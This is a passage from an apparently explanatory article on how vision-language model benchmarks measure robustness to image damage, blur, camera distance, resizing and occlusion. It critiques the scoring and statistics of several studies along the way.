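It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. To compare damage across the two, the researchers divided each loss by the visual gain and called the result the relative corruption error:

RCE = (accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy with damaged pictures) / VG × 100%

An RCE of 100% means that the model scores no better with the damaged picture than with no picture. Mild glass blur lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 8.2 points on MMBench and 5.2 on MMMU-Pro. The visual gains on these tests were 48.2 and 11.4 points, so the RCE was about 17% on MMBench and 46% on MMMU-Pro. The blur therefore removed a larger share of the picture's benefit on MMMU-Pro, even though the score fell by fewer points.

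The measure becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small, as it was for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, at 7.1 points. A strong elastic distortion, which stretches the image like rubber, lowered the model's score by 7.4 points, for an RCE of 104%. Yet its average RCE over all 133 settings was −6.8%, meaning that its score rose slightly on average when images were degraded. With 532 questions, a score near 31.5% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, so both results may largely reflect chance.

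The defocus filter in VLM-RobustBench has radii of 1, 3 and 5 pixels, which produce discs about 2, 6 and 10 pixels wide, close to those at f/4, f/2 and f/1 in the worked example. On MMBench, this filter was never among the five most harmful alterations for any model at any strength. The fifth most harmful alteration at full strength lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 7.8 points, so a 10-pixel disc lowered it by no more than that. The chess results suggest much larger losses from strong blur. The task may explain part of the difference, since counting depends on the edges between objects, while a dog is still recognisable when blurred. The models and pictures also differ, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the task.

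Strong upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolation, was the most harmful setting on MMBench for all nine models, lowering their scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points. Strong elastic distortion came next, with drops of 23 to 29 points. JPEG compression at a quality of 20 out of 100 lowered the three Qwen models' scores by only 0.3 points on average.

A net drop in score can understate how many answers change. Under mild glass blur, 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers went from right to wrong, but roughly 2% went from wrong to right, so its score fell by only about 8 points. The 10.6% figure matters more to a company that relies on particular answers.

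Reasoning before answering did not make the models more robust. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons first scored 91.1% on clean MMBench pictures and lost an average of 3.0 points over the 133 settings. The version that answers directly scored 90.2% and lost about 2.5 points.

All of these models are small and open. In a later version of the benchmark, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Saxena and colleagues expanded the set to 15 models, including a commercial one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The main results remained the same. Mild glass blur caused an average loss of about 8 points, and the largest loss was about 34 points. However, it is hard to judge any one model from an average over 15, and GPT-5.4-mini is small by the standards of late 2026.

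### Does worse-looking damage make a harder test?

Mild glass blur lowered scores by about 8 points on average, while strong darkening lowered them by only 1.6. This is the clearest counterexample to the assumption, common in corruption benchmarks, that a picture becomes harder for a model as the damage becomes more visible.

The explanation may lie in how each alteration changes the pixel values. Strong darkening multiplies every brightness value by 0.1, which leaves about 26 of the usual 256 levels but keeps every edge in place. Glass blur moves pixels around within small neighbourhoods, which makes edges ragged. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this disturbs the patches into which a vision encoder divides the picture. They did not test this inside the models, but it fits their finding that warping and resampling did more harm than noise or compression.

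Glass blur also became less harmful as its nominal strength increased. The three Qwen models lost an average of 7.0 points at the mild level, 5.6 at the middle level and 4.1 at the strong level. In the published settings, only the width of the smoothing changes between levels. If the pixels move equally far at every level, stronger smoothing may hide the ragged edges. The "strong" level would then be easier for a model than the "mild" one, and the labels would explain part of the paradox.

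Saxena and colleagues checked, for each model and alteration, whether the loss ever shrank as strength increased from one level to the next. It did in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Both rates are below the roughly 83% expected if strength had no effect and the three losses fell in random order. Many alterations also cause almost no loss at any strength, so a handful of questions can reverse the order of their losses. For example, the average loss from changing brightness was 0.23 points for the Qwen models at both the mild and the middle level.

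Across all alterations, stronger damage did more harm. On MMBench, only 2 of 378 combinations of model and mild alteration lowered the score by more than ten points, compared with 9 at the middle strength and 38 at full strength. The assumption that harm increases with strength therefore holds as a rough average and for most single alterations. It fails for comparisons between different alterations, because "low" glass blur and "low" darkening are not necessarily equally strong.

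The on/off alterations do not fit on a scale of damage. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average and inverting their colours by 10.1, although neither removes any information. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because Saxena and colleagues altered the pictures but kept the original questions and recorded answers. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about colour. A model that described the altered picture correctly would be marked wrong. In a rendered scene, the script can work out the new answer from the scene record.

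Difficulty also depends on the task. Zuo and colleagues built a network that estimates distance from a series of pictures with different focus, and it needs blur to work. Its accuracy was about 5% lower at f/5.6, where the pictures are sharper, than at f/1.4.

A stress test should measure the strength of the blur, such as by the width of the blur disc in pixels. The tester can then plot accuracy on a given task against blur strength and see where accuracy starts to fall. BYO-Eval's f-numbers suit this better than labels like "low" and "high", provided the tester also records the lens and the distances.

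### From a filter to a lens

A program with depth data for the whole scene can improve on an ordinary blur filter by calculating a separate blur disc for each distance. Huang and colleagues do this with objects placed at known depths. Their formula uses s₀ where the thin-lens formula has s₀ − f, which changes the result by only 2.5% for a 50 mm lens focused at 2 m. They also replace the disc with a Gaussian blur, which fades gradually from the centre outwards.

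Object edges remain a problem even when the distances are right. A wide aperture lets in light from slightly around both sides of an object. When a bracket close to the camera is out of focus, its edge becomes partly transparent and reveals parts of the background that would be hidden in a sharp picture. A sharp photograph doesn't record those parts. For this reason, Zuo and colleagues note that blur computed on a flat picture only approximates optical blur, even with a depth map.

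Blender's ray tracer, Cycles, avoids the problem because it has the whole scene. It traces rays through different points of the virtual aperture, and some of them pass behind the edge of the nearer object. In this respect, rendered blur is more faithful than a filter on a real photograph. Cycles is BYO-Eval's default renderer, and Zuo and colleagues used it to render 200 synthetic rooms as a counterpart to their photographs.

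*Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) describes a method for adding lens blur to real photographs. The method starts with a sharp photograph and uses a separate program to estimate the distance to each part. It then divides the photograph into layers, grouping parts that would receive nearly the same amount of blur. It fills in the background hidden behind nearer layers with invented but plausible content, blurs each layer separately, and stacks the layers from back to front. Errors in the estimated distances or the invented background carry over into the result.

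Lee and colleagues also start from the sensor's raw data, in which values are proportional to light, and blur the picture before applying the curve that brightens dark tones in an ordinary image file. The order affects how bright the blurred areas look. If a black pixel and a white one blend equally, the sensor receives half the white pixel's light, which an ordinary file stores as about 188 on a scale from 0 to 255. A filter that averages the stored values 0 and 255 gets about 128, which is much darker. On shiny metal brackets, such a filter would make the blurred highlights too dim.

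### What a real camera adds

The thin-lens formula describes a perfect lens, but real lenses contain several pieces of glass and have aberrations, which means they don't quite focus all the light from a point back to a point. Lee and colleagues calculated how 700 published lens designs spread the light from a point. Many of the shapes were neither discs nor Gaussian blurs, and they often became lopsided towards the corners of the picture. Two brackets at the same distance can therefore look different if one is in the middle of the frame and the other near a corner.

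To find out which of these details matter, Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained a network to remove blur, leaving out one part of their simulation each time, and tested each version on real photographs. Replacing the lens shapes with Gaussian blur lowered the quality of the restored pictures by 2.4 decibels, which means the squared error grew by about 74%. Leaving out sensor noise and the camera's internal processing lowered quality by 1.25 decibels. Treating everything in each small training picture as equally far away lowered it by only 0.2 decibels, though the restored pictures then had visible flaws at edges where the blur changed abruptly.

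This result raises doubts about rendered stress tests, because an ideal virtual lens gets variation with distance right, and that had the smallest effect on the average score. Lens shapes, noise and processing had larger effects, and an ideal lens leaves them out. But a VLM only has to answer a question, not reproduce every pixel as a network that removes blur must, so it may ignore differences that ruin a restored photograph. The experiment by Lee and colleagues can't show whether it does.

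Photographs of the same scene at several apertures would be a more direct check. Zuo and colleagues photographed 100 scenes with a 50 mm lens at six apertures from f/1.4 to f/16 and nine focus distances, or 54 pictures per scene. With suitable questions, their collection could become a blur test for VLMs. Changing only the blur was difficult, however, because refocusing a real lens also slightly changes how much of the scene fits into the frame. The researchers had to warp the pictures to correct for this. In older collections of this kind, Lee and colleagues found that brightness and colour shifted when the photographer changed the aperture, things moved between shots, and some of the supposedly sharp pictures were slightly blurred.

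Changing the f-number in Blender changes the blur but not the exposure, whereas going from f/2 to f/4 on a real camera also cuts the light to a quarter. To compensate, the operator has to add lamps, keep the shutter open four times as long, or amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise.

A longer exposure adds motion blur when objects are on a moving belt. Suppose the belt runs at half a metre per second, and the camera from the worked example needs 1/200 of a second at f/2. A bracket moves 2.5 mm in that time and smears over about 3 pixels. At f/4 the camera needs 1/50 of a second, and the smear grows to about 14 pixels, while the defocus disc of a bracket 35 cm behind the focus shrinks from 5 pixels to 2.5. The strongest motion blur in VLM-RobustBench has a similar length, 15 pixels, and it lowered the scores of the three InternVL3.5 models by 7.3 points on average. In a rendered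 test that varied only the f-number, f/4 would look better for this belt, but the real camera might well produce more countable pictures at f/2.

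## Camera distance and pixel density

Moving a camera back makes every object smaller in the picture. A bracket that is 60 pixels wide from one metre away is 30 from two metres and 15 from four, which leaves fewer pixels to show its edges and the gap between it and its neighbour. A longer lens or a finer sensor gives a distant object more pixels, so distance alone doesn't determine how much detail is left. Pixel density, the number of image pixels that cover one metre of the scene, accounts for distance, lens and sensor together.

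### From metres to pixels

The pinhole model treats a camera as a box with a tiny hole in front. The sensor, of height h, sits behind the hole at a distance f, the focal length. Light travels through the hole in straight lines, so the scene and its image form similar triangles, and at distance D the sensor covers a strip of the scene that is D × h / f high. If the image has H rows of pixels, its pixel density p is

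p = H · f / (D · h)

and the distance that gives a chosen density is

D = H · f / (p · h)

*SynDORBench* uses this formula to place its virtual camera. The camera has 1,080 rows of pixels, a 2.8 mm lens and a sensor about 3 mm high, like many security cameras. For a density of 43.8 pixels per metre,

D = 1,080 × 2.8 / (43.8 × 3) ≈ 23 m.

A density of 93.8 pixels per metre corresponds to a distance of 10.8 m, and 187.5 pixels per metre to 5.4 m. Seen from the side, a person 1.7 m tall is about 74 pixels tall at 23 m, 159 at 10.8 m and 319 at 5.4 m. The benchmark also raises the camera to several heights, and from 60° above the horizontal a standing person at 23 m would be only about 37 pixels tall. Defocus hardly matters here, because a lens with such a short focal length can keep all three distances sharp to within a pixel.

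### What reaches the model

The person at 23 m is 74 pixels tall in the camera's picture, but the model may never receive that picture at full size. If software shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 448 pixels wide and keeps its proportions, the person ends up about 17 pixels tall, little more than one 14-pixel patch. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, distinguish three designs: some older models resize every picture to one fixed size, others cut it into tiles and add a small overview, and a third group accepts pictures at their original size up to a limit. The 17-pixel figure applies to the first design. A model that uses 448-pixel tiles could keep much more of the person's detail.

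A better camera may therefore help less than you would expect from its specifications. With twice as many pixels in each direction, the person standing 23 m away is 149 pixels tall in the original frame. Claude models before version 4.7 shrink both cameras' frames to the same size, so the person is about 57 pixels tall either way. Under the newer limits, the person grows from 74 pixels to about 100, about a third of the gain in the original frame.

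Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure an object's size in visual tokens instead:

S = m · s / t

Here m is the object's size in the original picture (the square root of its width times its height, in pixels), s is the factor by which the picture is resized, and t is the width of a token in pixels. If the person at 23 metres is 74 pixels tall and 22 wide, m is about 40. A newer Claude model keeps the frame at full size and uses 28-pixel tokens, so S is about 1.4. If the frame is instead resized to 448 pixels and the tokens are 14 pixels wide, S is about 0.7, even though the camera's pixel density is the same.

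The number of tokens used to represent a picture can change the result even when the picture stays the same. Google's Gemini 3.8 lets the user choose this number. Shi and colleagues found that, in rendered pictures with targets 8 pixels wide, the model located 44% of the targets at the lowest of three settings, 54% at the middle one and 71% at the highest.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested how shrinking pictures affects a model's ability to read text in them. The researchers printed random five-character codes on plain grey pictures of four sizes and measured how tall the capital letters had to be for a model to read half the codes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels tall in a picture 1,024 pixels wide and 12 pixels tall in one 8,000 pixels wide. The researchers then applied Claude's older, stricter limit on image size themselves. On the largest pictures, the newer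 limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if shrinking were the only problem, letters would have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratios were 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1.73 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. On pictures 4,096 pixels wide, both ratios were about 1.55, somewhat below the prediction.

Shrinking can't fully explain why Qwen3.8-27B needed larger letters in larger pictures. The model received the three smaller picture sizes without any shrinking, yet the letter size it needed still grew from 5.4 to 9 pixels across them.

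### Finding a person at three distances

*SynDORBench*, published in September 2026, takes its distances from a European standard for security cameras. Under this standard, a human viewer needs 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, about 62 to observe what the person is like or doing, 125 to recognise somebody seen before, and 250 to identify a stranger. The scheme is called DORI, after the initials of the four tasks. The benchmark uses three densities, each halfway between two neighbouring thresholds.

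These thresholds are a weak measure of human vision. According to Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4*, the 250-pixel figure was based on the assumption that viewers could identify a person who filled the height of an old PAL television monitor. A new edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), appeared eleven months before the benchmark. It has seven levels instead of four, and the camera maker Hikvision reports that the density for identifying a person has doubled to 500 pixels per metre. The benchmark's distances are still valid, but its comparison with human ability uses outdated thresholds.

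The researchers rendered people in a desert, in an open field and at a ship wharf, from eight directions and four camera heights, with morning, noon, evening or midnight lighting. They also simulated night vision by using software to brighten the midnight scenes, remove noise and increase contrast. Each scene has only one person, so crowding and overlap can't be mistaken for effects of distance. They balanced each factor separately instead of rendering every combination, so pictures at different distances may also differ in other ways.

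The benchmark's 54,864 questions ask the model either to answer 1 if a person is visible and 0 if not, or to say what the person is doing. The researchers tested 16 open VLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and YOLO11x, a conventional object detector. None has more than about 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

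The table shows how five of them did on the first kind of question. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers.

| Model | Day accuracy, 5.4 m | Day accuracy, 10.8 m | Day accuracy, 23 m | Night macro-F1, 23 m | Night-vision macro-F1, 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E2B | 100% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.8% | 75.4 | 71.1 |
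| InternVL3-8B | 100% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 62.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 95.8% | 73.8% | 60.2 | 74.4 |
| YOLO11x | 95.1% | 85.4% | 53.5% | 45.0 | 49.1 |

In daylight, most of these models did well up to 10.8 m, but their results diverged beyond that distance. Model size does not explain the ranking, since gemma-3n-E2B is smaller than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Simulated night vision helped most models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse on the brightened pictures than on the dark ones.

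Naming the action was harder. One person without special training answered 300 of these questions, and the researchers scored every answer by how close its meaning was to the correct one. The person scored 0.94 at 5.4 m and 0.83 at 23 m, while the best model scored 0.84 and 0.83. The model's score barely changed with distance, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the model was already well behind the person at close range. Even the worst models scored at least 0.75, so the scale leaves little room to show a decline.

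### Why 95% can mean almost nothing

Across all lighting conditions at 5.4 m, gemma-3-4b-it correctly answered 94.7% of the questions about whether a person was present, the highest accuracy of any model. Its macro-F1 was only 50.4. The two scores differ so much because the correct answer to nearly every question at that distance is "yes".

For each class, F1 combines the correct answers with both kinds of mistake:

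F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

For the class "yes", TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong "yes" answers, and FN the number of wrong "no" answers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If 95 of 100 pictures show a visible person, a program that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 95%. Its F1 is 97.4 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 is 48.7, close to gemma-3-4b-it's result.

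The published scores allow an estimate of the real proportions of "yes" and "no" answers. SmolVLM2-500M, a very small model, evidently answered "no" to almost every night picture, so its accuracy there roughly equals the share of pictures for which "no" is correct. That share is about 8% at 5.4 m, 17% at 10.8 m and 33% at 23 m. The shares are about the same for the night-vision pictures, while "no" appears never to be correct for the daytime pictures. If the three sets count equally, a program that always answered "yes" would be right about 95% of the time at 5.4 m, 89% at 10.8 m and 78% at 23 m.

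A change of distance therefore also changes the mix of correct answers, which affects both accuracy and macro-F1. The paper states that both consistently fell with distance, but in its table macro-F1 was higher at 23 m than at 5.4 m for 11 of the 18 models. It would be clearer to report how many visible people a model missed and how often it reported a person nobody could see. The daytime accuracies come close to measuring the first, but they can't reveal false alarms because the correct answer in daytime was never "no".

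Some of gemma-3-4b-it's other scores are inconsistent. If a third of the night pictures at 23 m are "no" cases, its accuracy of 75.6% there implies a macro-F1 of at least 63, but the table gives 48.5. The researchers may have scored it on a different set of pictures, which would make its place in the ranking doubtful.

### Who decides whether a person is visible?

The scene file records where the person stands but not whether they are visible at midnight from 23 m away. The researchers therefore had people label 2,000 pictures and trained a classifier to label the rest of the night and night-vision pictures. The classifier used the person's size in the picture and how much their brightness, colour and edges differed from the surroundings.

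The classifier agreed with the human labels 90.5% of the time, so about one label in ten may be wrong. At 5.4 m at night, "no" labels make up a smaller share than that. Even a model that judged every image correctly could get a low F1 for "no", which may be one reason most models had a lower macro-F1 at night at 5.4 m than at 23 m.

The classifier also used measurements from both the dark picture and its brightened version. A person visible only after brightening might therefore count as visible in the dark picture too, and a model that reasonably answered "no" would lose a point. The nearly equal shares of "no" labels in the two sets fit this explanation but do not prove it.

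*SynDORBench* treats accuracy below 80% as operationally unreliable, a threshold taken from four earlier papers on detecting people, which did not test VLMs on these pictures. A program that always answered "yes" would pass at 5.4 m and 10.8 m, so meeting the threshold doesn't show that a model is fit for use. Acceptable errors also differ between uses, such as a burglar alarm and a visitor counter. The paper applies the threshold inconsistently too. It concludes that every VLM fails at night because none reaches an F1 of 0.8, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 81.2% at 5.4 m, and gemma-3n-E4B had 81.7% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.812 at 23 m.

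All of the benchmark's pictures are synthetic, so it can't show whether accuracy falls at the same distances in photographs. *Descriptor* (2025) describes DTPQA, a traffic benchmark better suited to checking this. One part comes from a simulator and the other from existing photographs of real traffic, both labeled with the distance to the object in question. The two parts show different scenes, but a tester can compare how steeply accuracy falls with distance in each. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), the best small VLM averaged about 60% on DTPQA, compared with about 85% for people.

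### Chess pieces from 1.7 to 7.5 metres

Arnould and colleagues tested distance by having the model name a single chess piece as the camera moved from 1.7 m to 7.5 m away in seven steps. The results below compare the average over all distances with a separate set of pictures in which the distance did not vary.

| Model | Accuracy, distance varied | Accuracy, no variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 68% |
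| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 70% |
| Mistral 3.1 | 44% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 50% | 48% |

Four models did clearly worse when the distance varied, and the other four, including Llama 4 Scout, did about the same. But according to the paper's appendix, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell as the camera moved away, as GPT-4.1's did. An average over all seven distances can hide such a decline if the closest pictures are easier than those in the comparison set.

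The sample sizes are also unclear. The paper gives 50 pictures in one place, 140 in another, and ten per distance (which would make 70) in a third. Even if there were 140 pictures at varied distances and 50 without variation, the 95% interval for GPT-4.1's 12-point drop would run from about −3 to 27 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

The appendix gives two incompatible descriptions of the same test. In one, the camera moves away from a single piece. In the other, several objects are spaced farther and farther apart, which reduces overlap and crowding. The main text and example pictures support the first description, but if the second were correct, the scores would not measure camera distance. The scene files could show which description is correct.

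If the test did vary camera distance, the 50 mm lens assumed in the blur example would give about 1,570 pixels per metre at 1.7 m and 356 at 7.5 m. Even the farthest chessboard would then have almost twice the pixel density of the closest person in *SynDORBench*. But a chess piece is much smaller than a person, and at 7.5 m a whole board square would be only about 31 pixels wide. Comparing the two tests therefore requires the object's size in pixels, after any resizing, as well as the pixel density.

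### How small is too small?

The number of pixels or tokens a target must cover to be found varies by model. Shi and colleagues gave 12 models an example of a symbol and asked them to locate every copy of it in a picture. The size at which a model found half the targets ranged from less than 0.3 tokens to 1.28. Newer models can find smaller targets. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 both receive about 1,090 tokens per picture, but to find 90% of the targets, Gemini 3.8 needed them to cover 0.76 tokens and Gemini 4 needed only 0.29, with equally few false reports. A distance limit measured on an older model may therefore be far too strict for its successor.

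How large a detail must be also depends on the task. Vohra and Xu used their reading test to predict which photographs were too coarse for a model, assuming that the important detail was 16 pixels tall. They then asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. They had predicted that nearly every photograph would be fine as it was for the Claude and Gemini models, but accuracy rose by 11 to 14.5 points when they cut the photographs into as many as nine tiles and sent these with an overview. Tiles also helped in a set of photographs where the typical target was 36 pixels across. Reading a printed code at a marked spot is easier than finding an object in a busy scene and answering a question about it.

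Sometimes the model receives enough pixels but too few tokens to use them. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a purple object that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong even though the colour was still visible in the shrunken picture. The model answered correctly after the researchers enlarged that region eightfold, which added no detail but spread the same pixels over more tokens. Enlarging the whole picture is less reliable. When Schild and de Melo did this with several families of mostly older open models, some improved at 1.5 times the original size but got worse at larger sizes, while others got worse immediately.

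A model also has more to search and report when a picture contains many objects. Shi and colleagues held the size in tokens constant and found that Qwen3-VL located both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. The one-person scenes in *SynDORBench* avoid this problem, which makes the effect of distance easier to isolate. In a crowded station, the same model might start to miss people at a much shorter distance.

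Upload limits can make a model's vision look worse than it is. OpenAI's default setting rejects pictures that need more than 30,000 patches, and Vohra and Xu counted each rejection as a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% on the full photographs, but 215 of the 601 questions failed because their pictures were rejected. It scored 79% on the remaining questions, and 83.7% on all 601 with tiles. A tester who raises the resolution to help with distant objects should record rejected pictures separately.

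When a detail was too small in the full photograph but clear enough in the tiles, the Claude and Gemini models both answered that they couldn't tell about half the time. But the Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high confidence in 43–48% of all such cases, compared with 5–9% for the Claude models. A user can therefore save money with Claude by sending the whole photograph first and the tiles only after an unsure reply. For Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, this scored within 1.4 points of always using tiles, with 62–70% of the image tokens.

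Many current systems can crop a picture and process the crop separately, which changes what a distance test measures. A crop from the original file can restore detail lost when the picture was shrunk, but not detail the camera never recorded. For the person at 23 m, a model that crops the original can recover all 74 pixels. Getting more than 74 would require moving the camera closer or changing the lens or sensor.

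## Overlap and occlusion

A closer camera or a finer sensor can't show the part of an object that is hidden behind another. Occlusion can make three tasks harder on the bracket belt: recognising a bracket from the one end that sticks out of a heap, counting brackets that overlap but all show at least an edge, and inferring that a deep heap contains brackets the camera can't see at all.

Researchers call all three "occlusion", though a model can be good at one and bad at another. *CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which VLMs recognised single, partly hidden objects with high accuracy. The VLMs in its own experiment made large errors when they had to count objects behind a cover.

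### How much is hidden, and which part

The hidden fraction of an object is the share of its image that another object covers:

h = 1 − V / F

V is the number of the object's pixels the camera sees, and F is the number it would see without the covering object. In a rendered scene, the tester can measure both by rendering it twice from the same camera position, with and without the covering object. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, using rendered rooms where they placed one piece of furniture between the camera and another piece.

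Hiding a given fraction of an object may or may not cover the part needed to identify it. For example, a playing card might show its value only in the top left corner. If a second card of the same size lies on top of it, shifted right by a quarter of a card's width, it hides 75% of the lower card but leaves the value visible. If the upper card is shifted left by the same amount instead, it still hides 75% but covers the value. A viewer can identify the lower card only in the first arrangement, although both pictures clearly show two cards.

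The hidden fraction also doesn't account for size. If three-quarters of a card's width is hidden and the card is 60 pixels wide, the visible strip is 15 pixels wide, about half the width of one of Claude's patches. If the card is 600 pixels wide, the strip is 150 pixels wide, which is plenty for reading a value. An overlap test should therefore record the number of visible pixels as well as the hidden fraction, and note whether the part needed to answer the question is visible.

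### When the picture no longer contains the answer

Suppose a scene file lists 14 brackets, and three of them are completely buried. A model that answers 11 has counted every visible bracket correctly, but the scoring script records an error of three. A person with perfect eyesight would make the same error, so it doesn't measure the model's vision. Pothiraj and colleagues give the example of a random pile of coins with one region covered. There may be many coins behind the cover or none, and no one can tell which from the visible coins.

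When an object was partly hidden, Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if human reviewers could reliably work out the answer from the picture. When less than 5% of the object was visible, they treated it as fully hidden, and "Cannot determine" became the correct answer to any question that required seeing it. The 5% limit is somewhat crude, since 4% of a large sofa may still be enough to tell which side of the room it is on.

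When the correct answer was "Cannot determine," GPT-5.4 gave it only 21.1% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing (23.3%). Gemini 3 Flash gave it 51.4% of the time. The models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the object was visible, so they could often detect that it was hidden but answered the other questions anyway. Telling GPT-5-mini to check visibility first raised its rate of correct "Cannot determine" answers from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

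For some models, the instructions make a much larger difference. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 202 pairs of simulated videos that differ in whether a wall hides the outcome. Given an ordinary question, Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning budget answered that it couldn't know in 21.9% of the hidden cases. When it was instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, that share rose to 88.9%. A tester who leaves out this instruction may conclude that a model can't detect missing evidence when it merely tends to answer anyway.

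A correct answer can also mislead a tester, because models fill in missing details from what is typical. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests models on pictures of objects that lack an essential part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the absence in 44.1% of cases and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 75.4%. If such a model correctly reports that a half-hidden car has four wheels, it may be relying on the fact that cars usually have four. That guess is usually right, but on a production line it would fail to catch a car with a wheel missing. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026), which deals with software that draws the hidden parts of objects, notes that several completions can be plausible. A tester who accepts only one will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

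### Overlapping cards

The poker scenes of Arnould and colleagues test how well models count objects that overlap but remain at least partly visible. The script lays the cards closer and closer together, and the question includes a warning that some of them might overlap. Each level has five images.

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell as the horizontal overlap increased, and it tended to undercount the cards at every level. Llama 4 Scout's undercount grew steadily, averaging up to five cards at the strongest overlap. Scout also tended to answer with a number from one to three, whatever the true count. It may have treated a row of overlapping cards as a single object.

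Blur had the opposite effect, making Scout report too many chess pieces. A user therefore can't correct Scout's counts by always adding or subtracting a few objects.

The overlap results are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size. Each level has only five images, so a single picture can shift the average. A model that misses four cards in each of four pictures and nine in the fifth has an average shortfall of five. GPT-4.1 also undercounted poker cards in the ordinary scenes, so overlap can't be the only cause of its errors here. To isolate the effect of overlap, a tester would have to measure the error on the same cards laid out with gaps between them, then subtract it from the error on the overlapping cards.

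Arnould and colleagues conclude that overlap caused most of GPT-4.1's difficulty, because its largest normalised errors occurred when there were only a few cards and they overlapped most. But as in the blur test, normalised errors can't show that the number of objects hardly mattered.

It is also hard to compare these levels with those of other tests, because the toolkit controls overlap through the spacing of the cards and Arnould and colleagues don't report hidden fractions. In a straight row of n cards of width w, with each card a distance s from the last, every card except the top one has a hidden fraction of 1 − s/w. The average over the row is

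average h = (1 − s/w) × (n − 1) / n

If each card sticks out from under the next by a fifth of its width, the average share of a card that is covered is 40% for two cards and 72% for ten. Adding cards at the same spacing increases the average overlap, so a test that varies both needs to separate the effect of the number of cards from the effect of overlap.

### Continuing a pattern behind a cover

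Pothiraj and colleagues test whether models can infer objects that are completely hidden. They place a black box over part of a regular arrangement, such as a grid of cans, and ask for the total, including any objects behind the box. The total can be worked out because the arrangement is regular.

One part of the test consists of 924 photographs from the FSC-147 counting dataset. GPT-4o selected photographs with clear patterns, and people checked them and placed a box over part of each pattern, leaving enough of it visible. The average photograph contains 61 objects, 14 of them under the box. The other part consists of 1,250 synthetic pictures, each with 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in a rectangle, circle or triangle. These contain ten objects on average, 2.7 of them under the box. Every picture comes in two versions, with and without the box.

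The error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = 100 × (1/n) × Σ |true count − answer| / (true count + answer)

If there are 12 cans and the model answers 8, the error is 4/20, or 20%. If it answers 16, the error is 4/28, or about 14%, so an undercount produces a somewhat larger error than an overcount of the same size. A reply without a usable number counts as an error of 100%.

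The four VLMs date from 2024, and three are small open models. The table shows their errors in percent, and the "added" columns show how many percentage points the box added.

| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Added | Synthetic, no box | Synthetic, box | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34 | 14.75 | 1.41 | 5.90 | 9.71 | 3.81 |
| Qwen2-VL | 18.96 | 29.33 | 10.37 | 6.63 | 11.74 | 5.11 |
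| Molmo | 25.90 | 32.49 | 6.59 | 8.40 | 17.73 | 9.33 |
| InternVL2 | 26.17 | 32.90 | 6.73 | 16.44 | 17.57 | 1.13 |
| Average | 21.09 | 27.37 | 6.28 | 9.34 | 14.19 | 4.85 |

Three students who didn't know the task had an error of 3.79% on 100 covered photographs and 0.92% on 100 covered synthetic pictures. The pictures therefore contained enough information to do the task, so missing information doesn't explain the models' much larger errors.

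Comparing the test's real and synthetic halves gives a rough check on whether synthetic results carry over, and the ranking of the models does. Without the box, the four models come in the same order in both halves, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. With the box, only Molmo and InternVL2 swap places, and they are less than half a point apart in both halves.

The size of the effect carries over from synthetic pictures to photographs only on average. The box added 6.28 points to the average error on photographs and 4.85 on synthetic pictures. InternVL2's error, however, rose by only about one point on the synthetic pictures and almost seven on the photographs, while GPT-4o's rose more on the synthetic pictures. Across the models, the rank correlation between the increases on the two halves is exactly zero. Someone who used the synthetic half to choose a model would have chosen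 well, but couldn't have predicted how much the box would raise that model's error on photographs.

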